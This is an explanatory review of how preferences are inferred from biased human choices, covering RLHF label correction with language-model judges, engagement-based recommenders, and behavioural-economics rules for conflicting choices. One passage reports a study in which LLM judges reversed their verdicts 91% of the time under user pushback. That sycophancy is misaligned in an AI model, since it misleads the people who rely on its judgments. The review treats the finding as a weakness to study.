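When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, lower fixed values of β and randomly assigned values also gave about 2%. Training on mostly biased labels therefore made the language model much worse than leaving it untuned, unless the judge was used, which made it much better. On a second dataset with only 21 test questions, the method scored 49%, compared with 9 to 10% for the alternatives, but its lead over the untuned model was not statistically significant.

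The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but gained at most one point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge tended to be wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. They also used labelled data to choose θ and k.

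This calibration is possible only when researchers know which answer is sound, and for most questions about values they don't. Suppose a rater prefers a gentle reply to someone who is dying over a blunt one. A judge might attribute her choice to a framing effect, but she may think that dying people deserve gentleness. If the judge lowers β, it supplies the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argue behaviour cannot provide. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But the research on cues suggests that some supposed biases in those experiments are reasonable inferences, and a judge that has learned the standard list of biases may penalise those inferences.

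A language model acting as a judge may also be too willing to agree with people. Wu asked 15 models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to compare answers. When a user then said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its verdict 91% of the time. Stronger models are now available, but a judge with this tendency would be badly suited to questioning a rater's choice.

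### Changing how raters choose

Developers can also keep the choice model and try to get people to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game about a delivery vehicle. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then compared short clips of driving. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge the clips by summed reward and others by regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. A control group received no such guidance.

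| What the researchers changed | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity beside each clip (about 40 people per group) | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it (10 per group) | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another (10 per group) | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question (9 per group) | Small | Not significant |

Developers could not display the quantity in practice, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Teaching and rewording are more practical. For the rewording, some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that teaching regret did not carry over to the second game because calculating it tired people. The control group's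 answers were already closer to regret than to summed reward, which also left less room for improvement.

Getting people to follow a choice model more closely does not always improve the reward inferred from their answers. People who had learned to calculate summed reward followed it closely, yet the rewards inferred from their answers led to good driving less often than those inferred from the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to the summed-reward model's difficulty in distinguishing between different rewards, which would remain even if raters followed the model perfectly. In most of the other tests, guiding people toward a model improved the inferred reward, including when the researchers changed only the question.

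Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider how a clip had changed the vehicle's prospects, including through luck. Answers instead shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

In the game, steering people could improve measurement because the researchers had assigned the reward and could check the inferred one against it. Raters of chatbot answers bring their own values, and changing the question may change what they judge. The same person could correctly give different answers to "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer would you rather receive?" To test whether steering changes only how people express their preferences, a developer could ask both questions of similar groups and interpret each set of answers with its own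 choice model. If the inferred rewards agreed, the wording would probably have affected only expression. If they differed, at least one choice model would be wrong or the questions would be measuring different things.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe collecting feedback for language models as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. As in a survey, developers select people, question them and combine their answers. But developers also tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, and the results determine what a model may say, which makes the process resemble content moderation. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including how developers define the population whose views they want and whether the questions measure what they are supposed to.

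Raters may disagree because they understand a word differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question will not reveal this, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently. A developer who mistakes the disagreement for a difference in values might build a personalised chatbot for each rater when a clearer question would have been enough. Raters may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

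### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Users of a video platform don't state their judgments of videos, so the platform has to infer what they like from what they watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that aims to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. While the reflective self is still interested, each video is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, she remains interested with probability q. Once she has lost interest, further videos are worth nothing to her, but she cannot always leave. With probability p, the last video appeals to the impulsive self, who starts another without thinking. The average number of videos in a session is

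length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the average value of the session to the reflective self is

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wants to watch and the second covers those she watches because she is hooked. Videos of the second kind add to the length but subtract from the value.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is zero. The user watches five videos on average and gets a value of 10. If the platform finds videos that hold her interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.9, she watches ten and gets a value of 20. If it instead finds videos that are harder to stop watching, so that p rises to 5/6, she also watches ten, but the value falls to 5. A platform that treats average session length as a measure of satisfaction would count both changes as equally good.

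If the platform keeps raising p, sessions grow to an average of 15 videos, where the value reaches zero. If p rises further, the reflective self, who can foresee how her visits will go, stops visiting. For the platform, engagement rises steadily and then collapses without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

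Engagement can be misleading even when users aren't acting on impulse. A series of long instructional videos may keep someone watching when one short video would have solved her problem. But if no content is very hard to stop watching and every item has roughly the same value, maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising value directly. The paper compares harder-to-resist content to potato chips and this kind to salad, since a host who refills the salad bowl whenever it is empty is doing what the guests want.

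Applying existing choice models to the potato chips example would lead to a different error with each model. Under the Boltzmann model, watching the eleventh video would count as further evidence that the user likes the videos. A cue-based model with encapsulated inference would imply that she overestimates how good the next video will be, and that better information might help. In the two-selves model, she already knows that she wants to stop. That model counts only the reflective self's value as the user's real interest, an assumption that viewing data cannot test.

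### Looking beyond clicks

Kleinberg et al. call inferring users' preferences an inversion problem, because the platform has to work backwards from behaviour to a state of mind. They cite an audit by Agan and colleagues, which found that Facebook's main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers allowed for the user's interest in the content. In India, they found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. Yet users said they valued both groups' posts about equally.

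The users might have said so because it sounded better. Two other findings make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the bias. In a laboratory version of a recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase it. Kleinberg et al. conclude that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks. The feed and the friend-suggestion tool also differ in other ways, so the laboratory result is the more direct evidence.

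The paper proposes comparing behaviours that need different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while reading to the end or writing a comment usually takes more. If a kind of post gets many clicks but few people finish it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what people value. Giving deliberate behaviour more weight would reduce the bias but not remove it, since even comments can be impulsive. To estimate what a fully deliberate user would do, a platform needs a mathematical model of how bias changes with deliberation, and Kleinberg et al. say psychology has few models that are precise enough.

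Engineers have already made a correction of this kind for search engines, where people tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. They used eye-tracking studies of this tendency to adjust how they interpreted clicks. In cue-based models, a high rank is a valid cue because search engines are designed to put the best results first. It becomes misleading when engineers count the resulting clicks as independent evidence that the ranking was right.

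Platforms can also ask users directly, and the two-selves model suggests some useful questions. One is how satisfied users were with a session. If satisfaction rises with session length, longer sessions probably reflect continuing interest. If it rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. Another question is how much users had wanted to watch. In the example where p is 5/6, they would say five videos on average, but would have watched ten. A platform should not simply minimise the gap between desired and actual viewing, because people who never visit have no gap.

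A small survey can correct a large set of behavioural data if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Kleinberg et al. imagine learning from a sample that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while teenage athletes mostly do not, and then applying this to everyone of a similar age and lifestyle. But few people may answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a live news recommender that sends readers weekly surveys, partly to learn about those who read without clicking much. The surveys were short, with one question per topic, but very few readers filled them in.

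Work on video recommendation has moved in the same direction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several studies, including one from Google, as evidence that questionnaires match users' preferences better than behaviour does. That conclusion partly depends on treating what users say as the standard. Experiments that change people's behaviour offer a separate check, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite two in which researchers had people stop using social media. The participants did not seem less happy without it, and some seemed happier, which would be surprising if the hours spent on it were a good measure of how much they valued it.

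## Which of a person's conflicting choices should count

In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that every student could leave with either a mug or money, so only the framing differed. If one student would give both answers, it is unclear what a mug is worth to her.

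An observer who uses a noisy-rational model would treat the gap between her buying and selling prices as random error and settle on about $5, a figure she never gave. An observer who adds loss aversion to the model and counts it as a mistake would discard the selling price and keep something near $3.12. But the gap doesn't show that the lower figure is right, since she might appreciate the mug properly only once she has it. Using a language model to discount biased ratings, as Horter and colleagues did, involves the same kind of decision. An observer who uses a cue-based model would ask which answer rests on better information. That can settle some conflicts, but it doesn't help here because owning a mug for a few minutes reveals little about it.

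### When to keep a cue's effect

Suppose an employee choosing between two pension funds treats the default as evidence, as the diner did with her salad. Fund B is worth 7 to her. Fund A is worth 10 if it suits her and 2 if it doesn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. With no default, she values A at 6 and picks B. She believes employers make A the default 80% of the time when it suits their staff and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so when A is the default, she values it at 8.4 and picks it.

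If employers set defaults this way, people like her who follow the default to A get 8.4 on average, compared with 7 from B. The observer should keep the default's effect and count the choice of A. If employers instead choose whichever fund pays them a commission, A suits her only half the time, even when it is the default. Following the default then gets her 6 on average, so the observer should remove its effect and count the choice of B.

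Her behaviour is identical in the two cases, so the observer has to study how employers set defaults. In both cases, he learns that she wants the fund that suits her.

The same reasoning applies to an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger is good evidence that someone would enjoy a chocolate bar now, but poor evidence that they would enjoy one next week. An observer could therefore remove the effect of when workers chose and keep the effect of when the snack would arrive. This works if hunger changed their forecast of how much they would enjoy the snack. If it changed how much they cared about taste compared with health, no fact can settle which weighting was correct.

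### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't require the observer to say which choice was the mistake. They describe each choice by the set of options and an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the observer treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Then

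x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

across all the contexts that the observer admits. The student would take the mug over $2 and $8 over the mug in both versions of the experiment, so the rule ranks those options. It doesn't rank the mug against $5, because she would keep the mug as a seller and take the money as a chooser. Bernheim and Rangel advise the observer to "live with whatever ambiguity remains". They prove that the rule never produces a cycle, and that it agrees with ordinary revealed preference when a person's choices are consistent.

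To apply the rule, the observer has to separate the options from the context. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. Features that would stay the same, such as a car's colour, belong to the option, and those that would not, such as the moment at which the person herself decides, belong to the context. They also count a person's objective information about the options as part of the option set. So an employee who follows an honest employer's default hasn't contradicted herself, since the default gave her information she otherwise lacked, but the observer has to know that the default was honest to conclude this.

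The rule becomes less useful as the observer considers more contexts, because almost any pair of options will produce conflicting choices in some context. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to exclude some choices, such as those made when a person was confused or manipulated. This brings back the problem of deciding what counts as a mistake. If someone decides against cake the day before but takes it when it is in front of her, one analyst might exclude the second choice as a lapse of self-control, while another might exclude the first on the grounds that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone cannot settle this, as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result suggests. The rule also counts a mistake as a preference if the person makes it in every context.

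### People whose choices do not change

Observers usually see each person choose in only one context, so they can't tell whose choices conflict. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that under four assumptions, observers can still learn what people whose choices don't conflict prefer. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.

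| Assumption | Meaning in the example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | The default doesn't change which outcome a customer prefers | The "frame" changes what people want, as winter does for hot chocolate |
| Exogeneity | Which default customers see is unrelated to how they would choose | Privacy-minded customers pick companies that ask them to opt in |
| Consistency | Customers who would choose the same way under both defaults prefer what they choose | They make the same mistake under both |
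| Monotonicity | The default never pushes anyone towards the other option | Some customers distrust the company and do the opposite |

Under these assumptions, anyone who opts in has acted against the default and would also share under the other policy. So 40% of customers consistently share. Similarly, the 35% who opt out consistently refuse, and the remaining 25% follow the default. Among the consistent customers, the share who prefer sharing is

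40 / (40 + 35) = 53%

For the restaurant's salad orders, the same sum gives two thirds, as the inertia model did.

The 25% who follow the default may have different preferences. The proportion of customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40%, if all of that group prefer privacy, to 65%, if none of them do, so the data don't show what most customers want. To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck suggest adjusting for observable differences between consistent and inconsistent people, such as age or income. Another method is to vary something that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they prefer, such as time pressure.

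They tried their approach on employees' enrolment in a pension plan. A sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. Sensitivity to the default was strongly related to employees' preferences, so the inconsistent employees could not be assumed to have the same preferences as the consistent ones. Under plausible assumptions, a majority of all employees preferred to enrol, but those likely to leave the firm within two years disproportionately preferred not to.

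If defaults are cues, monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail, because a customer who distrusts the company may take its default as a warning. Suppose 20% of customers always share their data, 30% never do, 25% follow the default and 25% do the opposite. Then 45% share whether the default is to share or not to share. But if everyone in the two inconsistent groups would prefer to share, 70% of customers prefer sharing, even though a majority refuses under either default. Goldin and Reck prove that such a reversal is possible when monotonicity fails.

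### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists instead try to correct the mistaken choice by asking what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. The best candidate for this agent is the slow, deliberate system in theories that divide the mind into two. But that system evolved after the automatic one and seems mainly to assist it, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

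They imagine Joe, who takes cake when the cafeteria displays cake prominently and fruit when it displays fruit prominently. They then give Joe perfect memory, intelligence, information and self-control. He now knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this may not determine which matters more. If it doesn't, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is displayed prominently. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, adds that nobody has defined a correct way to distribute attention. Even if Joe gives every attribute equal attention, the result depends on whether health and slimness count as one attribute or two.

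A similar difficulty affects corrections based on prospect theory. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory, but the theory gives no basis for deciding which choice is wrong. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting prospect theory to a person's answers, then replacing the distorted probabilities with the true ones. Infante and colleagues point out that this treats people as if they had misjudged probabilities that the question stated outright. They would accept the method as a way for a doctor to reconcile an unconscious patient's conflicting survey answers, provided nobody claimed to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

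The objection is weaker when there is an objective standard. Even Infante and colleagues accept that households which pay more than necessary for identical electricity are probably making a mistake. The employee misled by a commission-driven default also made a checkable mistake, since she believed something false about how employers set defaults. An observer can correct that belief without assuming she has a complete set of hidden preferences. Joe's case is harder because the display changes how he weighs enjoyment against health.

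In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) defends purification. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, recounts his example of someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one. Hausman thinks we can conclude that she would prefer fruit if she were rational, without supposing that an inner agent has done the weighing. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that regret depends on context too. Joe, for example, regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had been hungry in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit.

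Beck offers a different defence, defining purified preferences as those a person would have if she met standards of consistency that she herself accepts. These preferences need not already exist in her mind, so the definition avoids the psychological objection. But consistency alone does not determine whether Joe should give up his preference for cake or his preference for fruit.

Starmer and Sugden (2025) offer another defence, this time of the models themselves, in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*. They argue that many economists use utility maximisation as a flexible way to represent motives that might influence a reasonable person, without believing that people reason that way or have fully consistent preferences. Researchers can then add departures from utility maximisation one at a time to learn what each does. This is a good defence of using such models to explain and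 predict choices, but it doesn't show that removing a departure reveals what someone truly wants. Sugden, who co-wrote the original objection, presumably doesn't think it does.

### Nudging and communicating

Someone who designs how options are presented also has to decide which of people's conflicting choices should count. Thaler and Sunstein give the example of a cafeteria director, who has to put some food at the front. They argue that since any arrangement will influence customers, she should choose the one that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". This is a nudge, because it changes what people choose without removing any option. But if customers' judgments depend on the arrangement, she has to decide which judgments count before she can use them to choose an arrangement.

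Sher and McKenzie propose that the designer act as a cooperative communicator, who gives people accurate and useful cues and leaves the choice to them. Such a designer would make a pension fund the default only if she would recommend it to the people who will see it. She would describe a treatment by its survival rate if that rate was unusually high, or else state the usual rate. She would also try to make each fact as noticeable as it is important. Unlike a nudger, she could not be satisfied when someone makes the right choice for the wrong reason.

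The communicator's approach also makes choices easier to interpret, because it keeps defaults informative. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that some context effects have nothing to do with inference, and that no single approach suits every designer. For example, a truthful cafeteria director still has to put some food in the front row, and that placement influences Joe.

Nudging also works badly when people err in different directions. Automatic enrolment helps those who save too little, but someone facing eviction may need to save less. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, express this with an error term:

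ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Here D is what a person chooses, D* is what she would choose after careful thought with the information available at the time, ε is the gap between the two, and X stands for her circumstances and preferences. Taking every choice at face value assumes that ε is zero. Nudging assumes that ε has the same sign for everybody, or at least on average, and a typical recommender system assumes that it averages zero among similar people. None of these assumptions allows for people who have different preferences and also make different systematic mistakes.

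### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, questions whether preferences should be the final target. People construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting. Joe's choice of cake is one attempt to balance health, pleasure and spontaneity, and he may strike a different balance tomorrow. A system that aims to satisfy his preferences has no clear target when they change or conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For broader systems, they propose that everyone affected help negotiate standards that fit the system's social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant.

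Under this proposal, a good assistant that had seen Joe choose both cake and fruit might ask him, or remind him of a resolution he had made, instead of calculating which he preferred. Preferences would have a smaller role, but the assistant would still need to infer a great deal about what Joe wants, and much of its evidence would come from his choices.

How to treat a choice also depends on why it counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters' judgments that count as evidence from those that count because the raters have the authority to decide. The same distinction applies to the customer who refuses to share her data. If her refusal is evidence of how much she values privacy, a confusing form is a reason to discount it. If the decision is hers to make, the company should respect the refusal and ask again with a clearer form.

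### Algorithms that help people reflect

Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to help people move from D towards D*. They call D* a reflective equilibrium, adapting a term the philosopher John Rawls used for considered moral judgments. Their model for such help is Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which employees discussed their pension savings with a consultant and could commit part of future pay rises. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the advice. A single default would have treated everyone who met the consultant the same way, but 28% of them raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% did neither.

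An algorithm could offer similar help far more cheaply. Ludwig and colleagues had language models rewrite a court summons and two credit card offers in plain terms. They also gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a puzzle about a company that has spent most of its budget on a plane when a rival produces a better one. In an earlier study, 85% of students would have spent the rest of the money, but most would not when the question left out the earlier spending. GPT-4o advised ignoring the money already spent. Nobody measured whether people chose better after reading the plain versions or the advice. There is better evidence that clear information matters. When researchers redesigned New York's court summons, the share of people who failed to appear fell by about 15%.

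But a helper's own presentation is a cue. A language model that puts the most important credit card terms first has to decide which ones are important, and late fees matter far more to someone who often pays late. Even the human consultant influenced employees in this way. He limited the software's recommendation to a 5% increase in savings unless the employee was willing to go higher, and employees may well have read that figure as a judgment about what was right for them. The advice about the plane raises this worry less because it gives a reason the reader can check. Someone reading a summary usually can't check what it left out or why one fact came first.

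Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether people have reached a reflective equilibrium by showing a small random sample new framings and suggestions. People who have reached one should rarely change their minds. Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect, and it can mislead in both directions. A person may stick to a choice because the first presentation made a lasting impression, as the first form seems to have done in Loewenstein and colleagues' study of end-of-life care, or may change her mind because a new framing told her something useful.

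A more direct test would vary the helper. Suppose half the customers in the privacy example use a helper that lists the benefits of sharing first, and the other half use one that lists the risks first. Without help, the default changed the share who agreed by 25 percentage points. If the share who agree differs by only five points between the two groups, and the default no longer matters much, customers' choices have become less dependent on presentation. If it differs by 20 points, the helpers have largely replaced the default's influence with their own.

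A small gap would not show that the choices are good, because both helpers might leave out the same risk. Researchers would also need to check what customers believed about how the company uses their data, and compare helpers from organisations with different interests. Some customers might still answer differently even if both helpers gave them accurate and complete information. These customers may have no settled preference about sharing their data, in which case an observer should leave the two options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel recommend.
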